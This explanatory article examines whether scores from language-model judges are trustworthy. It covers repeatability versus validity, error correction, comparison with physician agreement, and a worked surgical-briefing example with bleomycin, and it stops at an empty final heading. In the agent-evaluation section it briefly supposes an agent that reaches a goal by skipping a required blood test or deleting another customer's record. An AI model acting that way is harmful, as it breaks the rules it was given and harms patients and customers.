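# Can scores given by language models be trusted as evaluation measures?

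## What soft metrics are and why their trustworthiness is disputed

A soft metric is a score that a large language model assigns by judging a piece of text, usually one written by another language model. Developers use these scores to compare models, monitor products after release and test whether a system is safe. For instance, a test of a medical chatbot may produce thousands of replies, more than doctors have time to read. A second model judges whether each reply contains dangerous advice, and the developer might then report that 97 percent did not.

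People disagree about how far to trust such a score. The judging model may score the same reply differently the next time, and nobody can inspect its reasons as they could a formula. Its skill also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with overt harms such as violence. That finding is based on how consistent the verdicts were, because the study had no expert answers to check them against.

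### How a judge works

The model that does the scoring is called the judge. Its prompt contains the output being evaluated, a rubric (the written criteria) and the required format for the verdict. Many prompts also ask for a short explanation, and some supply a reference answer. The judge returns a score such as 7 out of 10, a class such as "safe" or "unsafe", or, when the prompt contains two outputs, a preference for one of them. Because a rubric with several questions produces several verdicts on one output, evaluators count items. An item is one output, or one rubric question about an output, that receives a verdict.

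A judge model generates its score like any other text, by drawing each next word from a set of probabilities. If it gives 7 a probability of 60 percent and 6 a probability of 30 percent, repeated runs on the same prompt will return mostly 7s and many 6s. An evaluator can remove much of this variation by setting the model to always choose the most likely word. The score is still a soft metric, because it depends on how the model interprets the output and the rubric.

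A hard metric, by contrast, comes from a fixed rule or program that returns the same result for the same input. Suppose a chatbot is asked how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in 24 hours, and the reference answer is "4 g". If the chatbot replies "No more than eight 500 mg tablets", an exact-match program returns 0 every time because the two strings differ. A judge whose rubric is whether the reply gives the right maximum can work out that eight such tablets make 4 g and mark the reply correct, though it may not do so every time. If the reply is instead "4 g, or somewhat more if the pain is bad", a program that only searches for the string "4 g" passes it on every run, while a judge may well catch the error.

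In its documentation, the AI company Anthropic recommends exact match for tasks with clear-cut, categorical answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but prone to rejecting valid answers that take an unexpected form. It describes language-model judges as able to handle open-ended text, but variable between runs and in need of calibration against human graders.

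### Why judges replaced word counts

Before language models were used as judges, researchers mostly scored open-ended text by its overlap with a text that a person had written. BLEU does this for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries. Both are hard metrics, and both can score a wrong answer highly, because "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" share nearly every word. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that such measures also do not detect when an answer omits relevant information. It cites a test of a question-answering system for nuclear medicine in which string-based scores did not track radiologists' ratings at all. A judge's scores came closer to the radiologists' ranking of the answers, but still correlated only modestly with their ratings.

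*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) explains the change in much the same way, saying that overlap measures do not capture what people prefer and static rules cannot handle free-form text. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues formally introduced the alternative, "LLM-as-a-judge", in 2023. The older measures are still used in a lesser role. For example, *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, includes ROUGE only as a secondary metric because it aligns poorly with clinical judgement.

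### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) applies standard terms from metrology, the science of measurement, to language technology. Repeatability is how close results are when the same people measure the same object with the same procedure and instrument, under the same conditions and within a short time. Reproducibility is how close results are when one or more of those conditions changes, and a proper report states which ones.

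Belz illustrates this with a torc, a metal neck ring, in the British Museum. Records and new weighings put its weight between 87.2 and 92 grams. Most of the gap arose because conservators cleaned dirt and corrosion off the ring in 1991. But in 2021, one member of staff got 87.47 and 87.37 grams on a pocket scale, then 88.1 grams twice on a bench scale. Repeat readings on the same scale differed by at most 0.1 grams, but the two scales differed by more than half a gram.

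For a judge, repeatability means agreement between runs on the same input under the same settings. Reproducibility means agreement when the judge, its version, the wording of the prompt or the serving system (the software and hardware that run the model) changes. Hard metrics can also have reproducibility problems, because a fixed formula gives the same score for the same output, but the system under test may not produce the same output again. Belz also collected attempts to repeat an experiment with a program that grades essays by language learners. One team got 0.680 on a Mac and 0.722 after moving the same code into a software container.

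Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. Neither of the other two terms describes whether a score is correct. The pocket scale and the bench scale cannot both show the ring's true weight, however steady each one is.

Suppose experts give an answer 4 out of 10. One judge gives it 7 on each of three runs. This judge is perfectly repeatable but 3 points too high, and a thousand more runs would only make the wrong score look more reliable. Another judge gives 3, 4 and 5, which are noisy scores but average exactly 4. The noisy judge is better for estimating the mean quality of a thousand answers. It is riskier for passing or failing this one answer on a single run, because with a pass mark of 4, one of its three runs fails an answer that the experts would pass. The steady judge could also be useful if its scores were always 3 points too high, since one could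 subtract the error, but one can't learn whether that is true from its scores alone.

A judge can give the same score every time and still be wrong, so an evaluator needs more than evidence of repeatability, which can be measured just by running the judge again. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated samples from one prompt measure only the random variation in the judge's choice of words, and that any question about the judge itself requires either trusted labels or prompts with varied phrasing. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, agreed with itself almost perfectly across runs (0.992 out of a maximum of 1) but favoured answers based on their order in the prompt.

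Agreement among different judges does not establish validity either, because judges with the same bias will still give scores that look reproducible. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether a reply showed appropriate uncertainty. The comparison covered only 50 items, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other tests.

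### Three views of what a score must show

Assurance engineers, who build the argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, mostly ask where a score came from. Clegg and colleagues, at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy and a hospital in Bradford, worked through the example of a language-model judge that checks risk assessments before surgery. They concluded that such judges need "greater determinism from their metrics" in safety-critical settings. By this they mean explicit instructions for quantifying each metric, traceable evidence for each score, and proof that the arithmetic ran as a deterministic calculation. A judge can generate an explanation of its score, but that explanation is also generated text and doesn't guarantee how the score was computed. They would question the value of soft metrics even where these prove reliably consistent.

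They would keep using judges, and they accept that many language tasks cannot be evaluated deterministically. They propose a weighted basket of metrics, with humans reviewing critical verdicts when the evaluators disagree. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) takes a similar position on regulation that sets broad principles instead of detailed rules. It calls the judge "a strong baseline, not a deployable assessor", because the judge offers a narrative, while an auditor needs reasons that can be reproduced exactly.

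Statistically minded researchers treat the variation as measurement error, which they estimate and report. In *Skewed Score* (2025), Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute fit a regression in which the score depends on who graded the answer, which model wrote it and how long it was. This separates a judge's consistent bias from its random variation. In their simulated example, an expert and a language-model judge both grade 100 answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and the regression shows that the judge is consistently harsher. The expert can then rewrite the judge's prompt, or leave the judge as it is and adjust for its harshness.

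Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, object to publishing the raw percentage of answers a judge accepts. Suppose a judge rejects 10 percent of correct answers and accepts 30 percent of incorrect ones. Given 100 answers, half of them correct, it accepts 45 correct answers and 15 incorrect ones, so the developer reports 60 percent when the true figure is 50. Lee and colleagues estimate the two error rates from a sample with human labels, use them to correct the percentage, and add a confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a report should state which sources of randomness the interval covers, such as the choice of test questions or repeated runs of the judge.

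Single scores are much noisier than averages. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put 29 questions to two small judges 50 times each and attributed 44.7 percent of the variance in scores to noise within the same question. A single score had a margin of about 1.2 points either way. Both judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are well behind current models, so these figures are weak evidence about today's best judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also used GPT-4o-mini, but averaged over 200 instances per task and ran each soft metric ten times. The resulting intervals, between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, were narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones. But they were about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so *MÖVE* advises readers to look at broad tiers.

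Evaluators in medicine, and many who work with human annotation, point out that the usual alternative to a language model judge is a person, and people disagree too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's reply to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5 percent of the cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variance in the verdicts. Physicians agreed on replies that were clearly good or clearly bad and disagreed on borderline ones. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the same benchmark, two physicians who judged identical items agreed on 75.6 percent of them.

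On this view, a judge is good enough if it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. Several judges meet this standard. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judges scored within one point of clinicians in 79 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the quality being scored, while clinicians scored within one point of each other in 63 to 93 percent. Agreement within one point is a lenient measure, though, and low agreement between clinicians is easier to match. On the MedHELM benchmarks, Borgohain and Mariathas report agreement of 0.47 between judges and clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians, where 1 would be perfect.

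*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into a formal test, building on *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The test takes a panel of human verdicts on each item, replaces one person's verdict with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel drops by more than a small margin. A judge's accuracy against the majority verdict means little on its own, because a human annotator would not match that verdict perfectly either. Judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset in the default setting, and in 95, still under half, with the best prompt for each judge. So even people who accept human verdicts as the standard have to run the test for their own task.

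The statistical and human-standard views conflict over the expert's verdict. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that some agreed procedure has resolved their disagreement, and their error rates have no clear meaning otherwise. But the HealthBench physicians had no common verdict in more than a fifth of cases. Omar and colleagues remark that methods for correcting a judge's labels do not determine whether the judge may replace people. An assurance engineer could accept both points and still object that neither approach shows how the judge reached any particular verdict.

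Measured agreement between language model judges and experts can depend heavily on which expert reference is used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that compared judges with experts and found agreement between 66 and 96 percent, with a median of 83 percent. In one of the studies it covers, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time, but with the majority of the experts 51 percent.

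## Stating the safety claim: a hospital example

A language model judge that agrees with experts 83 percent of the time may be good enough for choosing between two drafts of a chatbot but far too unreliable for clearing patients for surgery. Whether it is reliable enough can't be decided until someone states what its scores have to show. A safety claim does this by setting a limit on harm in a particular use. In December 2025, Clegg and colleagues built a hospital example to examine such a claim, and they describe the scoring scheme in enough detail for a reader to calculate scores by hand.

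### Agents that prepare patients for surgery

Before an operation under general anaesthetic, a clinic reads the patient's record and writes a brief, a short account of what could go wrong. Staff sometimes miss something, and the authors' example is bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that may leave a patient's lungs sensitive to oxygen indefinitely. Anaesthetists routinely give far more oxygen than ordinary air contains, and this can scar the lungs of a patient who had bleomycin years earlier. The death rate in reported cases is high. An anaesthetist who advised the authors recalled that staff used to put a warning sticker on the front of the paper notes. In a digital record, the warning is often one flag among many.

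In the authors' system, language-model agents play the hospital staff. A surgeon agent suggests an operation. An anaesthetist agent reads the record, writes the brief and chooses which specialists to consult. Each specialist agent, such as a cardiologist or a kidney specialist, writes its own brief and copies the supporting passages word for word from the record. A judge compares the anaesthetist agent's brief with each specialist's and scores how well they agree, from 0 to 100. The authors acknowledge that hospitals don't check risk assessments this way. They imagined a human anaesthetist who uses the result as an initial assessment and might assume that it contains no critical errors or omissions because specialists have checked it.

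The judge gives five subscores between 0 and 1, and the total is their weighted sum.

| Subscore | Weight | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | The share of the specialist's risks that also appear in the anaesthetist agent's brief |
| Critical items | 30% | Whether the brief includes everything that the specialist's critical rules require |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | Contradictions and vague statements |
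| Prioritisation | 10% | Whether both briefs put the top risks in the same order |
| Actionability | 10% | Whether both briefs recommend the same monitoring, preparation and reasons to delay |

The critical rules, which the authors call quality gates, cover hazards the brief must not overlook. One of the kidney specialist's rules is to delay surgery or correct the patient's potassium first if the level is 6.0 or higher. If the evidence triggers a rule and the anaesthetist agent's brief leaves it out, the critical-items subscore can be at most 0.40, or 0.20 after several major misses. A major miss also limits the total to 69 and sends the case to a person. A total of 90 or more is graded High, 70 to 89 Medium, 40 to 69 Low, and anything less Very Low.

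### Working out the scores

Suppose the specialist lists ten risks and the anaesthetist agent's brief contains eight of them, so coverage is 0.8. The brief satisfies every critical rule (1.0) but makes a few vague statements (0.7), orders the risks differently (0.5) and omits some of the reasons to delay (0.5). The total is 24 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 5 = 78, which is Medium.

Suppose a brief is perfect except that it misses one critical rule. The critical-items subscore falls to 0.4 and contributes 12 points instead of 30, for a weighted sum of 82. The cap reduces this to 69, so the grade is Low and a person reviews the case. Without the cap, the grade would be Medium, and it would stay Medium even if the critical-items subscore were zero, because the total would still be 70.

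The cap only works for hazards on the list of rules, and the authors kept these lists short because that made the agents' briefs more consistent. The kidney specialist, for example, had two rules. If bleomycin isn't on the respiratory specialist's list, that agent may still name it as one of ten risks, and the anaesthetist agent may leave it out. Coverage then falls to 0.9. If the judge marks down nothing else, the total is 97 and the grade is High.

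The score can even reach 100 if both agents miss the bleomycin. Every risk in the specialist's brief is then also in the anaesthetist agent's, and neither agent has copied out a passage that would trigger a critical rule. The judge compares the briefs and their supporting extracts only with each other, so a gap they share doesn't lower the score. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that the cap is only a partial safeguard against this.

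A more capable judge would not help if it received the same material. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, states the general rule that a judge cannot distinguish a faulty case from the correct one if the error leaves the judge's input unchanged. To test this, Ghafouri took 193 correct records of an agent's work in a simulated hospital system and made 416 copies, each with one clinical error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six judges evaluated the correct and faulty versions separately. When they saw only the agent's final answer and the error had not changed it, they flagged 56 percent of the correct versions and flagged the faulty ones no more often. When they could see the agent's actions and the hospital system's replies, they flagged only 7 percent of the correct versions, and they flagged the same faulty versions 81 percentage points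 more often than the correct ones.

The judge in the York system would therefore need to see the patient's record. Even then it might overlook the omission, because a missing fact leaves no text to examine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the transcript of a consultation and a clinical note about it. Some notes had a fact removed and others had something added or altered. Across eight judge setups, judges scored the flawed note below an intact copy 79 to 94 percent of the time when content was added or altered, and 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 percent. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the most sensitive version still caught only 37 percent of the notes with omissions. Fox works for an evaluation company,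 which may have a commercial interest in such methods, but the team has released its test cases and all the verdicts.

### How much is "penalise"?

Clegg and colleagues also object to how the judge arrives at its subscores. For correctness, the judge's instructions are to check whether the brief's statements are "factually supported" by the evidence and to "penalise" inaccuracies. They don't specify how many points to deduct, or whether a more dangerous mistake should lose more points. In one of the examples, the brief states that a patient with heart disease has no drug-eluting stent (a small tube that keeps an artery open), but the specialist's evidence shows one. The mistake matters because patients with recent stents take anti-clotting drugs, which the surgical team needs to plan for. One judge might lower the subscore to 0.7 and another to 0.2, and both would have followed the instructions.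 In the first worked score above, that difference would change the total from 78 to 68, and the grade from Medium to Low.

A brief can also lose points for harmless wording. According to the model that wrote the prompt, a brief would be penalised for saying "low oxygen" when the record gives a saturation of 88 percent. The authors reply that the description is correct and that an anaesthetist knows what it means for the operation. Adding the number wouldn't make the patient safer, but deducting points could send the case to a person needlessly. If neither brief mentions a risk, neither loses points for being vague about it, so a high specificity score can make an assessment look more thorough than it is.

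Coverage has similar problems, although it looks more like a hard metric. When the authors asked the model how it calculated coverage, its output described dividing the matched items by the specialist's total. The prompt did not give this formula, only a request for the percentage of the specialist's "salient" risks that the other brief also captured, allowing for synonyms. The authors call the measure a Jaccard index, which ordinarily means the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. If the specialist lists ten risks and the anaesthetist agent twelve, with eight in common, the model's formula yields 0.80, while the Jaccard index is 8 divided by 14, or 0.57. This changes the total by about 7 points. A language model might use either formula, or produce a plausible number without dividing anything.

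A program can do the division reliably, but a person or model still has to decide which items match. In the trial, the anaesthetist agent changed "arterial oxygen saturation" to "SpO₂". A judge that doesn't recognise the two as the same thing will count a risk as missing. Developers could supply a list of synonyms, but they would then have to test that the judge uses it.

The authors make three demands in response to these problems. Explicit quantification would replace "penalise" with a stated deduction. Traceable evidence would let a person check a score against the record. The York system did store the passages behind each brief, but the authors found them hard to match with the briefs when records were complex. Deterministic calculation would have a calculator or program do the arithmetic and leave a trace.

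These demands are sensible, but they would not have caught the bleomycin omission that both agents made. Despite the omission, a program could correctly calculate 100 from five well-defined subscores, each with its evidence attached. The study also can't show how common such failures are, because Clegg and colleagues report no error statistics for the judge or the briefs. They reason that the results would depend on the model. Their paper is an argument with a worked example, and the University of York's record lists it as a preprint.

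### Does a trustworthy score have to be deterministic?

Determinism is not enough to make scores useful. A program that gives every brief 85 points is deterministic, and anyone can trace its arithmetic, but its scores don't distinguish good briefs from bad ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Noisy but Valid* that a judge gives no information about which answers are bad if it flags good answers as often as it flags bad ones. A judge that gives every answer the same score is the simplest case.

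Existing hard metrics can fail in the same way. The benchmark Ghafouri used has its own grading program, which compares answers with a reference and applies fixed rules to the orders an agent submits. Ghafouri deleted a required laboratory check from 38 correct runs and left the order that should have depended on it. The grading program accepted all 38, and would do so every time it graded them, because its rules check the order, not whether the agent looked at the blood test first.

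Judges can be very consistent and still respond too little to what they are supposed to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that judges scored 0.945 on keeping a verdict the same when only surface features of a text changed, but 0.319 on changing it when the substance changed. Clegg and colleagues likewise question soft metrics, even consistent ones.

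Whether determinism is necessary is harder to settle. The arithmetic should be deterministic, because a program can add five weighted subscores exactly with almost no computation. But developers can't always make a judge deterministic when it reads the briefs, even if they want to. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer the temperature setting, which developers used to reduce randomness in a model's choice of words.

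Feng and colleagues show that a noisy judge can still support a claim about a failure rate. Like Lee and colleagues, they estimate the judge's two error rates from a small sample with human labels. They then set a stricter pass mark to allow for these errors and the uncertainty in the estimates. With the right pass mark, the chance of certifying a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit stays below a chosen level, such as 5 percent. If the judge is too inaccurate, the method is less likely to certify a safe model than a test that uses only the human labels.

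This guarantee assumes that the labelled sample comes from the same population as the cases in use. A sample of 200 ordinary surgical patients might include no one who has had bleomycin, and we could then learn little about that hazard from the judge's average error rate. Clegg and colleagues also warn that two errors of the same type can differ greatly in severity. An average error rate counts omitting an allergy to sticking plaster the same as omitting a past bleomycin treatment.

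The York authors do accept judges. Two of them, Habli and Lawton, contributed to *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025), which uses a judge to find dangerous failures in conversations between patients and a clinical chatbot. *MATRIX* checked that judge against annotations by expert clinicians. Clegg and colleagues cite its claim that the best models outperformed clinicians in a blinded assessment of 240 dialogues, but they still want a rigorous evaluation of any such judge. Checking whether a brief is complete is also a different kind of task from classification. Clegg and colleagues observe that most judges with adequate reported performance in safety-critical settings do classification, where omission is not a risk.

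The most defensible arrangement for the hospital is probably to use both a fixed rule and a judge. The rule could search every record for bleomycin before any agent writes a brief, and the judge could handle hazards that can't be reduced to a search, with its errors measured on cases that include rare dangers. Ghafouri's results give this some support, since judges combined with a rule-based checker that had access to the full hospital record detected 97 percent of the injected errors. But that figure probably overstates how well the combination would work, because the checker's rules cover many of the same kinds of error that Ghafouri injected.

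### Writing a claim that a score can support

The human anaesthetist in the example is in effect claiming that a brief graded High contains no critical errors or omissions. The score can't support this claim, because it measures agreement between two briefs, and the claim is about the patient. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticises the same leap in AI research, where developers use results on exam questions as evidence of general reasoning. A better claim would state the intended use, the possible harm, how much error is tolerable and in which direction, and whether it concerns a single case, a rate or a ranking.

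The use includes the patients, the setting and what people do with the score. "Adults booked for planned surgery at this hospital whose anaesthetist also reads the record" describes a much safer use than "surgical patients". The wider use may include emergency patients with incomplete records and anaesthetists who read only the grade.

Bleomycin shows why the harm must also be chosen carefully. Lung injury from oxygen is the obvious choice, but doctors disagree about how much oxygen contributes to it. *Anticancer Chemotherapy and it's Anaesthetic Implications (Current Concepts)* traces the debate to a report of five patients who died of acute respiratory failure after receiving bleomycin and then more than 39 percent oxygen during surgery. A later study of 77 patients given more than 40 percent oxygen found minor lung complications in a quarter of them, but no acute respiratory failure or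 deaths. It concluded that careful control of fluids mattered more. *Review of cancer therapies for the perioperative physician* still recommends keeping oxygen at or below 30 percent, while calling the data conflicting, and a UK guideline, *Development of a best-practice clinical guideline for the use of bleomycin*, advises patients to avoid high concentrations.

A claim about lung injury would depend on which view is right. It's better to define the harm as a brief that leaves out a bleomycin treatment mentioned in the patient's record. Clinicians can check for this omission by reading the record, and an anaesthetist needs to know about the treatment whichever view is right.

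The claim should then give separate limits for missed hazards and false alarms. In Ghafouri's experiment, judges that saw the agent's actions but not the hospital system's replies missed none of the most dangerous errors, but they flagged 44 percent of the correct runs. When judges also had the replies, the agent's reasoning and a safety checklist, they missed 3 percent of those errors and flagged 6 percent of the correct runs. A hospital that cares only about misses would choose the judge with less information, and its staff would have to review nearly half of the correct cases. The difference in misses is uncertain because the most dangerous category had only 12 errors and no clinician had reviewed the categories.

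No standard figure exists for how many misses are acceptable. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that assessors must justify the evidence they require by how severe errors are, how they are distributed, whether their consequences are reversible, and what alternatives exist. Scarred lungs don't heal, so a hospital should tolerate far fewer overlooked bleomycin treatments than unnecessary reviews.

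#### A single case, a rate or a ranking

The anaesthetist cares most about a claim about a single case, such as that this patient's brief leaves out nothing critical. Average accuracy doesn't establish that claim, and using several judges may not either. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out that a majority vote doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict on an individual item, and that some items are risky even when the judges largely agree. A hospital therefore also needs a rule for when a person must check the record.

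A ranking claim might be that version B of the agents writes more complete briefs than version A. A judge can get this right while making many mistakes about individual briefs, if the mistakes affect both versions equally. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges re-evaluate 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. They measured agreement on individual pairs with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's kappa was only 0.30, although it gave the same verdict every time the researchers repeated a case. Its ranking of the nine chatbots still had a correlation of 0.89 with the users' ranking. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a ranking correlation of 0.17.

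Only one user voted on each pair, so some of the disagreement may come from unusual votes rather than bad judging. But the judges also made mistakes that affected some chatbots more than others. Three of the five judges favoured systems from their own provider more than the users did.

A method that never reads the documents can still produce a good ranking of search systems. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) tested search systems using 256 human labels per set and a baseline that labelled every remaining document irrelevant. The labels agreed with human assessors less than chance would predict (−0.34, where 1 is perfect), but the resulting ranking of the systems still had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ranking. Presumably the human labels included in the test supplied much of the useful information.

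Using the same judge for both versions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines how researchers compare attacks on AI systems, argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. If version B only copies the specialists' wording more closely, the judge may match more items and raise the coverage subscore without the brief identifying any more risks. Even a correct ranking doesn't limit the harm, because the better version may still omit bleomycin too often.

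To approve the system as a whole, the hospital needs a claim about a rate. With illustrative limits, it could read: "Among adults having planned surgery at this hospital, at most 1 in 1,000 briefs graded High omits a critical item that is in the patient's record. The system sends at most 1 in 10 complete briefs to a person unnecessarily." Clinicians could test this claim by comparing a sample of briefs with the full records.

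Stating the rate this way also shows how accurate the judge must be. Suppose the anaesthetist agent omits a critical item from the briefs of 200 out of 10,000 patients. The judge catches 90 percent of these omissions, wrongly flags 10 percent of the complete briefs, and grades the rest High. The briefs graded High then include 8,820 complete ones and 20 incomplete ones. About 1 in 440 of them is therefore incomplete, which is more than twice the limit. To meet the limit, the judge would have to catch about 96 percent of the omissions. A judge that sees only the briefs and extracts can't do that if the specialist agents miss the same item in more than about 4 percent of those 200 cases.

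## Choosing between a hard check and a judge

The claim that at most 1 in 1,000 briefs graded High omits a critical item depends on many smaller facts, and someone has to choose how to check each one. A program can look up whether a patient's potassium was 6.0 or higher. To find out whether the brief tells staff to delay the operation, someone or something has to read it. An evaluator can ask these questions about each fact, in order:

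1. Can a program determine the fact from data it has access to?
2. Does the program's test cover what matters? A test can reject answers that are right, and it can accept answers that are incomplete.
3. If the answer to either question is no, is there a part of the criterion that code can handle, leaving the rest to a judge?

A program that passes the first two questions is a better choice than a judge. If no part of the criterion is suited to code, the judge has to score all of it, and the evaluator has to measure the judge's errors by comparing its scores with expert labels.

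### Four criteria worked through

The kidney specialist's potassium rule in the York hospital example also applies if the patient's electrocardiogram (a trace of the heart's electrical activity) has changed. Code can compare the potassium level with the limit exactly, provided the laboratory system stores the level with its unit and time. But the electrocardiogram may come with a free-text report, and doctors can describe the same change in several ways, so a judge would have to read it. The evaluator also needs a judge for the brief itself, because "monitor potassium" is weaker advice than "delay if potassium is 6.0 or higher". The code can still be wrong if a patient has several results on file and it reads the first instead of the latest, and it will repeat that mistake every time.

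A program can do nearly all of the checking for a drug dose. If the rule is 15 mg per kilogram and the patient weighs 62 kg, code can calculate the dose of 930 mg, convert the units and compare the result with the order. The abbreviations for milligrams and micrograms (mg and mcg) differ by one letter, but the units differ by a factor of 1,000. Clegg and colleagues cite work on medical reasoning by language models in which numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations appeared disproportionately often in the faulty reasoning. Their own cardiology agent had instructions to recheck its numbers "digit-by-digit", but that doesn't prove that it did so, whereas a program can compare every digit with the record. A correctly calculated dose may still be too high for this patient, for instance because of poor kidney function or because another prescription contains the same drug, and the program will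 approve it unless it checks those facts too.

A program can also inspect the result of an agent's action. Suppose a customer-service agent writes "Your refund has been issued". A judge that reads only this message can't tell whether it is true, but a program can query the database for the amount and the account number. ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* recommends evaluating agents by such outcomes rather than by how plausible their text is. Its example is τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates users and checks whether the agent's tool calls leave the database in the desired state.

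A program that checks only for the refund would not detect whether the agent had also deleted another customer's record, so the test should compare the whole database before and after. The agent may also have broken a rule to reach the right state, for example by skipping a required blood test, as in Ghafouri's experiment. The guide describes a metric for this, completion under policy, which gives credit only if the agent broke no rules.

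Programs are well suited to checking numbers, units, identifiers, permissions, final states and arithmetic because an evaluator can usually state or compute the right answer in advance. These are also cases where a tiny difference in the text can be a large difference in fact, such as the difference between accounts 4481 and 4418, or between permission to read a record and permission to change it. Running a program on every case costs almost nothing, and correcting a mistake in the program fixes it for every case.

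A hard check can't fully measure whether advice is harmful, because that depends on the patient and on what the whole sentence means. "Take ibuprofen for the pain" suits most adults but could injure someone with advanced kidney disease. A program that searches for the word "overdose" would flag "Go to hospital after a paracetamol overdose even if you feel well", which might save a life. Code can still catch some harmful advice, such as a dose above the maximum or a drug on the patient's allergy list, but a judge has to assess the rest.

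### How well judges grade tool calls

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a function and its arguments. A program can score these calls if it has the correct ones for comparison, so researchers can test how well a judge does the same job. For *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) at the software company ServiceNow generated 3,808 office tasks in fields such as IT support and contract management. Each task offers 8 to 19 tools and has a correct sequence of two to five calls. The researchers wrote easy, medium and hard versions of every request, making the harder versions vaguer but keeping the correct calls the same. Five models then planned the calls.

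A program scored each plan between 0 and 1 on four criteria: the choice of tools, the names of the arguments, the order of the calls, and how much of the request the calls covered. Six judges scored the same criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the correct sequence in the prompt and once without it. Alignment is 100 percent minus the average gap between the judge's scores and the program's. If a judge and the program agree on three criteria, but the judge gives 1 for order and the program gives 0.33, the average gap is 0.17 and alignment is 83 percent.

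Alignment fell as requests became vaguer. On plans by Llama 3.3 70B, the judge QwQ-32B fell from 96.6 percent for easy requests to 87.5 for hard ones when it had the correct sequence, and from 95.6 to 84.4 when it did not. On hard requests without the sequence, each of the six judges averaged between 78 and 80 percent across the five models' plans, although they ranged from a small open model to GPT-5.4. Combining the six did not improve on the best one. Verma and colleagues conclude that alignment has a ceiling, set mainly by the difficulty of the task, that a more capable judge can't exceed.

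These percentages overstate how well the judges did. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the average score the program gave the plans. For Llama's hard plans, that is 84.5 percent, and the six judges without the correct sequence reached 83.3 to 84.6 percent. For its easy plans, it is 96.1 percent, which none of the six reached. The judges beat this baseline on plans that contained more errors. Their prompt told them to start from full marks. Starting from 0.5 instead improved alignment by 4 to 6 points on the two smallest models' plans, but by at most 1 point on the others.

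Having the correct sequence didn't help every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment was 3.9 points lower on average with it. When the researchers gave Gemini the sequence from a different task, its alignment on medium and hard requests was the same as with the correct sequence, which suggests that the sequence's content had little effect on its judgments.

Although none of the six judges is among the leading models of late 2026, the results are a good reason to let a program compare tool calls when the correct ones are known. But the program made mistakes too. One request asked whether a purchase of $184.73 was unusual. The correct sequence analyses the time of the purchase, then the amount, and then combines the results. Llama did the first two steps in the opposite order, which makes no difference because neither depends on the other. Because the program compares calls position by position,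 it gave 0.33 for order, while QwQ-32B gave 1. Checking the final result would have avoided the problem.

Human annotators reviewed the program's scores for 120 hard tasks and accepted 92.7 percent of the scores. They accepted only 82.5 percent of the scores for arguments, mostly because the program deducts marks for extra arguments that the tool permits. Only one person reviewed each task, and seeing the program's score first may have made the annotators more likely to accept it.

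### When a repeatable check measures the wrong thing

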